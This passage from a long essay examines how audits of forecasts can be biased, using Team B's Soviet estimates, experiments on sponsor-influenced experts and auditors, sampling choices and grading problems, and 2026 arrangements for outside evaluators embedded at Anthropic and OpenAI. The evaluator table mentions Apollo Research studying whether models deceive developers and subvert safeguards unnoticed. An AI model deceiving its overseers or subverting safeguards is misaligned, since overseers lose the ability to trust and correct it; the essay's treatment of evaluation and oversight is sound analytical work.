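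Team B may still have been correcting a real underestimate. Wallop recounted that analysts first judged that the Soviets would not try to match the American number of missiles, then that they were unlikely to exceed it by much, and were wrong both times. Pulcini also describes the growth of the Soviet arsenal in the 1960s as unexpected. In May 1976 the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending.

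But the CIA made that correction three months before Pipes's panel first met, and it did not change the estimate of how many weapons the Soviets had. The agencies may already have overcorrected on warheads. In 1974 they projected that Soviet long-range missiles would carry 7,000 to 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, whereas Podvig puts the Soviet plan at 6,200 to 6,500. The board was right that earlier estimates had been too low, but by 1976 some of the most important ones were too high. A participant at the September joint meeting, whose name the CIA has blacked out, had said that underestimates and overestimates tended to follow each other in cycles.

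### A right answer from an uninformative panel

If the archives had instead revealed a Soviet plan for a first strike, Pipes's panel would have been right, and Moynihan and Wallop would have felt vindicated. The panel's verdict would still have had a likelihood ratio of little more than 1, because its members would probably have reported a greater threat whether or not the plan existed.

The accuracy panel's discussions, by contrast, may well have depended on the evidence, but the result was still wrong. A good procedure makes a verdict more likely to follow the facts, but it can't supply facts that nobody has. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat the accuracy of a panel's answer as proof of whether the panel was fair.

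### Balance and false balance

The committee's remedy was a panel with a broader range of views. The main objection is false balance. If nearly all the evidence supports one side, a panel with equal numbers from both makes the question look open. A middle position isn't necessarily safer. The midpoint between the estimates of missile accuracy before and after Team B is 435 metres, which is further from the truth than the agencies' original 470, because both estimates were below the true figure.

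A balanced document can also leave the reader without an answer. In early 1977 Bush circulated an estimate of Soviet objectives that gave two lines of argument and was meant "to help the reader understand the argument, rather than to resolve it". Carver had warned that rival estimates would leave decision makers at the mercy of "technical shamans", unable to tell which one to believe.

The objection is strong against giving each side half of the conclusion but much weaker against having both sides share the checking. A panel of five people who expect overestimates and five who expect underestimates can still vote unanimously that a particular forecast was too high, and that vote would persuade more people than the same vote by ten people who had all expected overestimates. If the panel publishes each member's vote and reasons, readers can see whether the evidence changed anyone's mind.

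Somebody still has to choose the members, and there are at least three ways to take that choice away from the sponsor.

**Opposing parties.** Each camp names half the panel. This is close to Wallop's preference for separate teams that each make the best possible case, and it stops the sponsor from picking weak opponents. But Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA after Bush, thought that polarising the teams had backfired in 1976, because the CIA's analysts expected extreme views from the outsiders and took more extreme positions in self-defence. This method also excludes people who think both camps are wrong. Mitchell, who studies debate, stresses that a fair contest needs an outside judge. In 1976 the CIA director kept the authority to issue the final estimate, and the rules provided only for a later panel to review the experiment.

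In selection by lot, the sponsor, or preferably someone else, lists qualified people and picks the panel from them at random. Nobody can then select members for their opinions, but the balance of opinion on a small panel can differ greatly from that of the list. If 70 of 100 qualified people lean one way, about 16% of random five-person panels will have no members from the minority, and in another 16% the minority will hold most of the seats. With nine members, the chance of having none from the minority falls to about 3%. A lottery also reproduces any bias in the list, so whoever writes the list has much of the power that the board had in 1976.

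Moynihan's test would favour people whose past predictions came true. It rewards accuracy rather than representing opinions, so false balance is less of a problem. But an audit often exists because people disagree about the record. Moynihan thought that recent events favoured Team B, but much of his evidence was that official Washington had come to agree with it. People who always predict a greater threat will also look accurate after a decade in which the threat grew. A sponsor should therefore look at resolved predictions on many subjects and check for errors in both directions.

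Team B itself usefully recommended that each major estimate include a review of the previous two to ten years of estimates, done by analysts who had not written them. It also recommended that the membership of any future adversary team change every time.

The three methods can be combined. For an audit of AI forecasts, someone other than the sponsor could list people with the relevant skills and a decent forecasting record, including some who belong to neither camp. The camp that thinks AI risk was exaggerated and the camp that thinks it was understated could each strike out a few names, and a lottery could fill the seats from the rest. The panel would lose some of the most outspoken experts, though it could still call them as witnesses. The procedure also wouldn't screen out members who hope the sponsor will hire them again.

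## Who pays the auditor and who controls publication

An auditor who hopes for more work from the same sponsor may sincerely believe that this doesn't affect the verdict, so asking the auditor is of little use. Researchers have instead tested the effect by giving paid experts identical material and changing only who they thought the client was.

### One set of files, two clients

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' case files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert scored the offenders on two standard instruments for judging risk: the Static-99R, which mostly counts facts such as age and past convictions, and the Psychopathy Checklist, which requires judgements about traits such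 as lack of remorse.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The gap was larger on the checklist, where it reached 0.85 standard deviations for one offender. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means a randomly chosen "prosecution" expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen "defence" expert about 73% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if the side made no difference.

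Nobody had offered the experts more money for a helpful score. They may have hoped for more work or felt that they were on a team, and the experiment can't separate the two. A flat fee therefore isn't enough to keep an auditor neutral. The difference between the instruments also matters for AI forecasts. An auditor checking whether a model passed a named test by a certain date has little room to favor the sponsor, but one deciding whether AI has "transformed" the legal profession has at least as much as an expert scoring remorse.

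Courts are an extreme case because they have two declared sides. The sponsor of an audit may never say which answer it wants, but the auditor will know the answer if the sponsor has spent years arguing that AI forecasts are too high.

### What checks of method can miss

Medicine has much more data, though it isn't experimental. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 out of 100 other studies reached favourable conclusions, about 67 out of 100 company-funded ones would.

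The company-funded studies didn't look worse on the usual checks of method, and they did slightly better on blinding. But their conclusions agreed less well with their own results. A sponsor can influence a study in ways these checks don't detect, such as testing a drug against a weak competitor or leaving a disappointing study unpublished. Companies may also fund studies of products they have good reason to think will work, which would explain part of the gap without any bias, though the review can't establish how much.

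A reader who looks only at how carefully an auditor graded each forecast could therefore miss the sponsor's influence completely.

### How honest auditors drift

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) tries to explain why accountants approved the misleading accounts of companies such as Enron. It argues that deliberate corruption is the exception, and calls the more usual process "moral seduction". In this process, an auditor who depends on a client gives it the benefit of the doubt on a borderline item. The next item is slightly worse but resembles the one already approved, so rejecting it would mean admitting a mistake. After several years the auditor, without ever deciding to lie, is defending accounts that a newcomer would reject at once.

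This is a theory based on psychological research and the history of American accounting, so it doesn't show how common such drift is. It does fit the experiment on forensic experts, and it describes a plausible way for an audit of 200 AI forecasts to go wrong. Suppose the third forecast is ambiguous and the auditor grades it as the sponsor would. To be consistent, the auditor must then grade every similar forecast the same way, so one decision in the sponsor's favour may determine 20 verdicts.

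If this account is right, codes of ethics and threats of punishment will do little, because they are aimed at people who know they are cheating.

### Why disclosure alone does little

The usual remedy is to tell readers who paid. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested such disclosure with jars of coins. Volunteers guessed how much money a jar contained after getting advice from somebody who had seen it more closely. Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they earned more for accurate guesses, about $20 when they earned more for high guesses, and about $24 when the volunteers also knew about the incentive for high guesses.

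The volunteers discounted the advice they had been warned about, but not by enough. Their guesses averaged about $14 with honest advisers, $17 with advisers who had an undisclosed conflict of interest, and $18 with advisers who had disclosed one. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest that disclosure can lead advisers to exaggerate, either because they feel free to or because they expect their advice to be discounted. Professional auditors have reputations to protect, so the effect on them may be smaller.

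Even perfectly rational readers can learn from disclosure only that an auditor may be biased, not by how much. Disclosure also can't restore the information lost when an auditor gives in to pressure. A reader who knew exactly how often the pressured auditor in the opening section gives in would still learn almost nothing when that auditor reports "overestimated".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) praises METR's candour but argues from the disclosure that METR isn't meaningfully independent, since an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw. Someone who trusts METR can read the same disclosure as a sign of honesty. Readers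 can't tell from it whether METR's conclusions would have been different without the ties. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues similarly states that RAND's donors have no influence over its findings, which may well be true, but an outsider can't check it.

### The Gujarat experiment

A more effective remedy is to change what the auditor depends on. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories have to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Under the old system each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

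- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter in their chimney smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories responded by polluting less. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the false reports were mainly due to the arrangement rather than a shortage of honest auditors.

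The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. This makes it less useful to a field that can adopt only some of them.

### What carries over to AI

Back-checks carry over best to audits of forecasts, where both the predictions and the outcomes are mostly public. Suppose an auditor grades 200 forecasts and bends ten of the grades towards the sponsor. If a second grader repeats a random 40, there is about a 90% chance that they include at least one of the ten. The second grader shouldn't know the first grade or who is paying, or the same loyalty could affect both grades. Unlike a wrong emissions reading, a single disagreement about a vague forecast doesn't prove bias. Showing bias takes a pattern in which the first grade favours the sponsor in most of the disagreements.

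Rechecking a dangerous-capability evaluation is harder, because another team needs access to the same version of the model. The developer controls that access and may have since replaced that version.

**Random assignment** needs several qualified auditors. If a sponsor chooses freely among four teams, each team can improve its chances of the next contract by giving the answer the sponsor expects. With a lottery, each team has a one-in-four chance whatever it concludes. Four teams would be enough for forecasts, but fewer may have the skills and security arrangements needed for evaluations inside AI companies. A lottery also doesn't correct a bias that all the teams share.

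Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators inside the company. It has also said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. METR, by contrast, relies on donations. It says it has taken no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, although it does use large amounts of free model access from the companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute, as well as funders with a long-standing concern about advanced AI, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

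This frees METR from the companies it evaluates. It may be less useful for an audit of whether AI risk was overestimated, where the concern is dependence on donors who have a view about AI risk. Open Philanthropy, which sponsored Muehlhauser's early audit, has also funded the forecasting site Metaculus and the research group Epoch AI. If the same few donors support most of the qualified people, pooling their money would leave everyone dependent on the same opinions. A pool for this purpose needs contributors who expect opposite answers, and someone neither side controls to distribute the money.

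Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. Researchers there could check an auditor's reading against a second reading from the same chimney, which was close to the truth. In an audit of forecasts, the only quick check on a grade is often another person's grade, and paying for agreement encourages graders to guess what others will say. If the graders share a bias, the payment rewards it. A sponsor could still pay for accuracy on the parts that have a definite answer, such as whether the auditor quoted and dated each forecast correctly and included every forecast that belonged in the sample.

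Another difference is that the regulator in Gujarat could take control of the auditors away from the factories. Nobody has that authority over the private sponsor of an AI audit, so the sponsor has to agree by contract to give up control.

### What AI companies agreed to in 2026

AI companies began signing contracts of this kind with outside evaluators in 2026. The agreements mostly cover current models rather than past forecasts, but they show which powers a sponsor with a strong interest in the result will give up and which it tries to keep.

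Earlier terms gave the companies a great deal of control. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains excerpts from its contracts at the time. Evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. One clause treated the evaluator's own work and the terms of the agreement as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI offered to pay all of its evaluators, though some declined, and it said no payment depended on the results.

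A company that can veto a review may not use that power. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an assessment for METR that Anthropic could have blocked or redacted in any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text. That is reassuring about this review, but readers can't tell how many others a veto has stopped or softened.

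#### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that METR's team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the announcement, gives more of the terms. The team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined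 beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The redaction terms were broader this time. According to the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help its competitors develop AI faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

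Anthropic's reason for the redactions is legitimate, but it overlaps with the question METR was asking, because the best evidence that AI speeds up research may also be what a competitor would most like to have. A redaction rule can therefore unintentionally hide one kind of finding more than another. METR's conclusions are public, but readers have to take them largely on trust, and METR itself reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

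METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

#### OpenAI and four evaluators

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations that will work inside the company. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The details differ:

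| Evaluator | Access and scope | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers | Six people for four months, with selected models and training data. They examine whether models subvert safeguards and whether anyone would notice. | Two reports. OpenAI can redact evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. |
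| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Researchers analyse models from the inside to help monitor and debug training. | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will also publish findings. |
| METR | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (a form of training by reward). METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of monitoring, is planned. | OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay. |
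| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. OpenAI decides on requests for more. | OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information. Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally. |

Many of the details about payment and publication come from the evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve its staff. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but still part of the wider OpenAI organisation.

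Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. This is a major improvement on the 2025 contract, which made the terms themselves confidential. But Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) records quite a restrictive rule on conversations. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

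In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to others, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* had reported that the restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

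Limiting an audit's scope can therefore protect a sponsor almost as well as a veto over publication. If an evaluator can examine only one training run, a clean report is evidence about that run only. Problems elsewhere can't appear in the report, so the sponsor doesn't have to censor anything. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role, by contrast, looks like contract work, which may be valuable, but readers shouldn't count help with debugging as an outside evaluation.

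### The terms that matter most

An audit of published forecasts involves few secrets, so its sponsor can accept stricter terms than an AI company can. The most important term is the auditor's right to publish without the sponsor's approval, combined with a public announcement at the start that gives the question and a date for the report.

The announcement matters because it lets readers notice when a report is suppressed. Suppose the auditor from the opening section, who is right 85% of the time, works for a sponsor who expects "overestimated" and suppresses half of the reports that find the opposite. The chance that no report appears is 42.5% if the forecasts were not too high and 7.5% if they were. The ratio is about 5.7, the same as for a published contrary verdict, so a missing report should shift readers' beliefs as much as that verdict would have. This works only if readers know that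 the audit took place and should be finished by now. The drawback for the sponsor is that it can't suppress a report that is simply bad, though it can have its reply printed alongside.

The next option is for the sponsor to fix the fee at the start and deposit it with a third party, who pays when the auditor delivers the agreed work, whatever the verdict. The sponsor then can't withhold payment from an auditor who delivers everything but does it carelessly. The auditor might still favor the sponsor in the hope of further contracts, so the sponsor should also promise either not to hire the same auditor for a few years or to choose the next one by lot. In such a small field, that could mean losing the best available team.

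The contract should list the only categories of information that may be redacted, and let the auditor say what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it. Someone outside the sponsor's organisation should be able to read the full version. Under these terms, the sponsor has to pay for legal work and accept some risk of a leak, and readers may become suspicious of an innocent redaction. For an audit that uses only public forecasts, the list could be empty.

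Publication delays need a limit, perhaps 30 days for the sponsor to correct factual errors, with an extension only if publication would expose an unfixed security flaw. This gives the sponsor less time to prepare its response and prevents it from delaying publication until the subject has dropped out of the news.

The auditor should also be free to publish a log of the documents, people and models it asked for access to, showing which requests the sponsor refused. This costs little money, but it makes every refusal public, including those the sponsor has good reasons for but can't explain without revealing a secret.

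Finally, the sponsor should pay someone else to repeat a random fifth of the grading. This raises the cost of grading by up to 20% and may produce evidence that the verdict the sponsor liked was wrong.

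## Which forecasts are counted

Even an auditor whom nobody can pressure may report the wrong direction of error, because the choice of which forecasts to count can determine the result before any are graded. Suppose forecasters made 50 predictions about benchmarks (standard tests of what AI models can do) and 50 about deployment (how widely people and companies use AI). Of the benchmark forecasts, 35 were too low and 15 too high, while 35 of the deployment forecasts were too high and 15 too low. Across all 100 forecasts, 50 were too high and 50 too low, so the errors have no overall direction.

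Suppose 70% of benchmark forecasts and 30% of deployment forecasts are too low. At those rates, an auditor who grades 40 benchmark forecasts and ten deployment forecasts will find that 31 of the 50, or 62%, are too low. An auditor who grades ten benchmark forecasts and 40 deployment forecasts will find that only 19, or 38%, are too low. The two auditors will report opposite directions of error even though both graded correctly. Larger samples with the same mixes would only make both results look more certain. The AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus also shows a split between benchmarks and other measures.

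### Two counts of the same forecasters

In the early 1970s, many American scientists and officials believed that their government always overestimated Soviet nuclear forces and that these overestimates drove the arms race. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist whom Team B later considered asking to critique its draft, attacked this belief in 1974. He set out his evidence in a 1976 essay, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009).

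Wohlstetter searched the US Defense Secretaries' annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972 for long-term predictions of how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy. He found 51 that he could compare with the actual numbers up to mid-1972. Each gave a low and a high figure. The midpoint was above the actual number only twice, and even the high figure reached the actual number only nine times.

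He gave good reasons for choosing these forecasts. The forecasts named a date and a quantity, and the United States could later count the missiles reliably. They formed a well-defined set, unlike intelligence predictions in general. They were official, and the Secretary used them to justify his budget. None of these reasons depends on whether a forecast was too high or too low.

But the set begins just after the "missile gap", when American agencies had expected far more Soviet intercontinental missiles than appeared. Wohlstetter discussed this overestimate, and replied that in the same years the agencies had predicted too few medium-range missiles. Both claims agree with the later history by Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, which covers more weapons and more years:

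| Soviet weapon and date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, 1955–57 | 700–800 | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers | Too high |
| Medium bombers, 1954–57 | About 700 by 1958 | More than 1,400 by 1960 | Too low |
| Intercontinental missiles, 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 | Too high |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers, 1960 | 250 by mid-1961, then steady | 709 at the peak | Too low |
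| Intercontinental missile launchers, 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 | Too low |
| Backfire bombers, Team B in 1976 | 500 by 1984 | 235 | Too high |

These six are illustrations rather than a sample, so their even split is not evidence about forecasts in general. They show how much an audit's result depends on the weapon and the starting year. According to Garthoff, the agencies overestimated intercontinental missiles from 1957 to 1961 and underestimated them from 1963 to 1968, and from the mid-1970s they generally overstated the military threat.

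Les Aspin, a congressman who chaired a subcommittee overseeing the intelligence agencies, examined a wider set of forecasts. By then others were accusing the agencies of chronic underestimation. Aspin's *Debate Over U.S. Strategy: A Mixed Record* (1980) opens with two contradictory quotations. Daniel Graham, the retired general from Team B, said that the agencies had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force for a decade after the missile gap. The scientist George Kistiakowsky said that over 20 years the government's experts had usually overestimated the danger. Aspin reviewed forecasts of eight major weapons developments, from the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 to the more accurate missiles of the 1970s. He found overestimates, underestimates and at least two forecasts that were accurate or nearly so.

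Wohlstetter's count refutes the claim that the government *always* overestimated Soviet forces, but it can't establish that the government generally underestimated them. Aspin's wider set is better evidence on that question, though it has only eight cases and somebody had to decide which developments were major. A list that starts from weapons developments can also leave out forecasts of weapons that never appeared, such as the mobile missile-defence system that Team B expected.

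Wohlstetter and Aspin also counted different things. Wohlstetter counted each forecast, so he could count one mistaken belief many times. For example, all four annual statements from 1962 to 1965 gave too low a figure for 1967. In some years the Secretary told Congress that the new estimates were of the same general order of magnitude as the last ones. The 51 forecasts are therefore much weaker evidence than 51 independent errors would be, and they might make up only two or three entries on a list like Aspin's.

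A narrow sample can also do practical harm. In January 1964 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Congress that past estimates had consistently overstated Soviet missile strength. He cited three forecasts, from 1959, 1960 and 1961, all far too high, and asked his listeners to keep them in mind when discussing the new estimates for 1967 to 1969. The new estimate for 1967 was about 120 launchers too low. Pulcini recounts that in 1969 Melvin Laird, President Nixon's Defense Secretary, asked for comparisons with previous estimates that would reveal errors in both directions.

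### Lists of failures

McNamara's three forecasts were all from the missile-gap years. Another way to determine the result in advance is to choose forecasts by how they turned out. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions labels its entries either "Open" or "Closed (falsified)", so it has no label for a forecast that came true. Its open entries include a 1998 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033.

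The archive's entries up to 2017 are also one-sided. They all predict that machines will do something, such as become chess champion within ten years or do any human work within 20. None is a forecast that a machine would need decades to do something it then did in two years, although that would also be an incorrect AI prediction. Readers therefore can't use the archive to compare overestimates with underestimates, even among failed forecasts.

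An auditor could still use the archive to find forecasters, and then grade every dated prediction each of them made, including their successes and underestimates. But these forecasters would all have at least one known failure, so they might have worse records than other forecasters.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Newspapers often choose in the opposite way, by asking who predicted an event that surprised everybody else. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects headlines of this sort, including "He told us so" after the financial crisis of 2007–08. It also describes the case of six Italian scientists convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn the public about an earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009. They were acquitted only in 2015.

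If people judge forecasters only after extreme events, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict one every time. Lerch and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation in which part of each outcome is predictable and the rest is chance. Two forecasters both know the predictable part. The honest one reports it, while the exaggerator always adds 2.5, a large amount given that 95% of outcomes are below 1.64.

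Over 10,000 cases, the honest forecaster misses by 0.64 on average and the exaggerator by 2.51. But in the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes, the honest forecaster misses by 1.35 and the exaggerator by only 1.16, even though the exaggerator has no extra information.

This happens because an extreme outcome usually takes some luck, which nobody can foresee. When the outcome is 2, the honest forecast averages about 0.67 and the exaggerated one about 3.17, which is slightly closer. The solution is to group cases by forecast rather than by outcome, which makes the bias obvious. Outcomes average 2 when the honest forecaster predicts 2, but −0.5 when the exaggerator does.

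The same mistake can favour either side of the argument about AI. Looking only at breakthroughs that surprised most experts makes people who always expect a breakthrough look good, while looking only at predicted disasters that never came does the same for people who dismiss every warning. It is better to take all the events to which a forecaster gave a probability of, say, at least 70% and count how many happened. For auditors especially interested in extreme events, Lerch and colleagues also discuss scoring rules that give those events more weight without rewarding exaggeration, but these rules need forecasts with probabilities.

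### Building the list

The sampling frame is the full list of predictions from which an auditor draws the ones to grade. For the audit question proposed earlier, it would contain forecasts about AI capabilities and harms that were published between 2022 and 2024 and came due by the end of 2026. Whoever builds the frame has to find these forecasts without being guided by how they turned out.

The auditor should write the search rules before searching. The rules should specify the sources, the dates and what counts as a forecast, precisely enough for two people to produce nearly the same list. Forecasts that people remember are a poor sample, because many are famous only for being spectacularly right or wrong. Existing collections can also mislead. Garthoff preferred new material for his volume of intelligence documents over documents printed in earlier collections, so an auditor who sampled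 from it would see too little on the missile gap and Team B.

Wohlstetter's requirement of a date and a quantity makes forecasts easier to grade, but it can change the mix of topics. Forecasts of benchmark scores usually have both, while many forecasts about jobs or public harm have neither. If the auditor drops the vague forecasts, a list that began with equal numbers of each kind may end up mostly about benchmarks. The auditor should keep the vague forecasts on the list and report how many on each topic could not be graded.

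Each camp should be able to add sources but not individual forecasts. People who think AI was oversold might name company announcements and investors' reports, while people who think it was underestimated might name sceptical newsletters and expert surveys. The auditor then takes every eligible forecast from each source, including those that weaken the case of the camp that named it. This adds work, and a camp could flood the list by naming a source with thousands of forecasts, so the rules need to limit how many the auditor takes from each source.

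An audit should select forecasts by their due dates, not by whether their outcomes are already known. Suppose a forecaster gives 2035 as the median estimate for when AI will reach each of 100 milestones, and AI has reached 15 of them by the end of 2026. An auditor who grades only those 15 will find that every forecast underestimated AI progress, although a good forecaster would expect some milestones to come early. The other 85 can't count as overestimates until 2035 has passed. Waiting for the due date avoids this bias, but an audit in 2026 of forecasts made from 2022 to 2024 can then judge only short-term forecasting.

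#### Strata and random draws

The auditor then divides the frame into groups, called strata, by topic, horizon and type of forecaster. In the example at the start of this section, an auditor who reported the benchmark and deployment results separately would find that 70% of forecasts were too low in one group and 30% in the other, regardless of how many forecasts came from each. The auditor could still publish an overall figure, but would have to say how much weight each group had.

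A forecast's horizon matters because a forecast that is nearly due may mostly describe the present. Wohlstetter imagined an analyst who predicts ten new missile launchers every year while the other side builds 100. By the tenth year there are already 900, so the analyst predicts a total of 910 and the real total is 1,000. The forecast looks 91% right, although the analyst is still predicting only a tenth of the new launchers. When Wohlstetter counted only launchers that the other side had not yet started to build, the typical official forecast was about a third of the real number. An auditor who mixes forecasts made a month ahead with forecasts made three years ahead may greatly overstate how well forecasters predicted change.

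Dividing forecasters into types, such as company staff, academics and professional forecasters, can reveal opposite errors that cancel out in the total. But the groups quickly become small, so it is better to use a few broad ones. For example, three topics, two horizons and three types of forecaster would split a sample of 180 forecasts into 18 groups averaging ten each.

If a group of forecasts is too large to grade in full, the auditor should grade a random sample. The sample should be drawn using numbers that nobody can choose, such as the results of a public lottery on a date announced beforehand. Otherwise, someone who dislikes the first sample can secretly draw another.

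#### Repeated and copied claims

Suppose the frame has 20 original forecasts, of which 8 were too high and 12 too low, and newspapers repeated one of the high ones 30 times. The share of forecasts that were too high is 76% (38 of 50) if every appearance counts, but 40% (8 of 20) if each original counts once.

The auditor should trace copies of a forecast to their origin and count them as one. Predictions that the same person repeats every year are harder to handle, because the person may have reconsidered them each time. Counting only the last version favours forecasters, because they knew more by then, while counting only the first ignores their corrections. A reasonable rule is to group the versions and draw one at random. The auditor can report separately whether forecasters improved as the date approached.

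### Should influential forecasts count for more?

A simple count gives a forecast that shaped a law the same weight as one that hardly anybody read. Equal weighting suits a study of how well forecasters predict AI, but not a study of whether bad forecasts misled a government. Wohlstetter chose the Defense Secretaries' forecasts partly because they influenced budgets. Garthoff records that during the missile gap, Army and Navy intelligence consistently made lower and more accurate forecasts than the official estimates. Those forecasts should count fully if the question is whether anybody judged the Soviet missile force well, but the official estimates should get more weight if the question is what the president was told.

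Weighting forecasts by their influence can change an audit's result. If nine forecasts were too low and a tenth was too high, 90% were too low. If the tenth had ten times as much influence as each of the others, the share weighted by influence is 47%.

The main objection to weighting forecasts by influence is that people often measure influence after the outcome. People may mention a failed prediction thousands of times because it failed, so weighting by mentions would again select forecasts by outcome. It would also count the copies that the auditor removed. A safer measure uses only records from before the due date, such as how often officials cited a forecast in hearings and policy documents during its first year. This would miss private briefings, which may have mattered more.

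The sponsor may reasonably decide whether the audit is about influence, since that is part of the question. But the sponsor shouldn't decide which forecasts were influential, and neither should an auditor who has already seen the grades. Someone else can use the early records to weight the forecasts by influence, and the auditor can publish the weighted and unweighted results together.

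## How each forecast is judged right or wrong

An auditor with a fair list of forecasts still has to decide whether each one came true. Most forecasts can be read in more than one way, and a grader who always resolves the ambiguity in the same direction can change the overall result. American intelligence agencies found it hard to grade their own work.

### The validity studies

In April 1955 the heads of the US intelligence agencies decided to check their joint estimates against later events. Over the next seven years the agencies produced about 150 "validity studies" covering more than 200 estimates, on subjects from Soviet missiles to unrest in Spain. These studies were largely self-assessments. When the agencies revised an estimate, those that had contributed to the old one sent in critiques of it, and the Board of National Estimates, which had overseen the original, combined them.

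The studies used roughly three verdicts for a judgement: valid, wrong, or too early to tell. The declassified files have so far shown no common criteria for choosing between them, and most studies summarised their findings in a page or two without counting anything.

Most studies concluded that the main judgements had held up. Without fixed criteria, though, the graders could excuse failures. For example, those who reviewed a 1956 estimate of Soviet science noted some developments it had missed, but added that these were of a kind that intelligence "does not expect to predict". That may be fair, but they made that judgement after the developments had happened.

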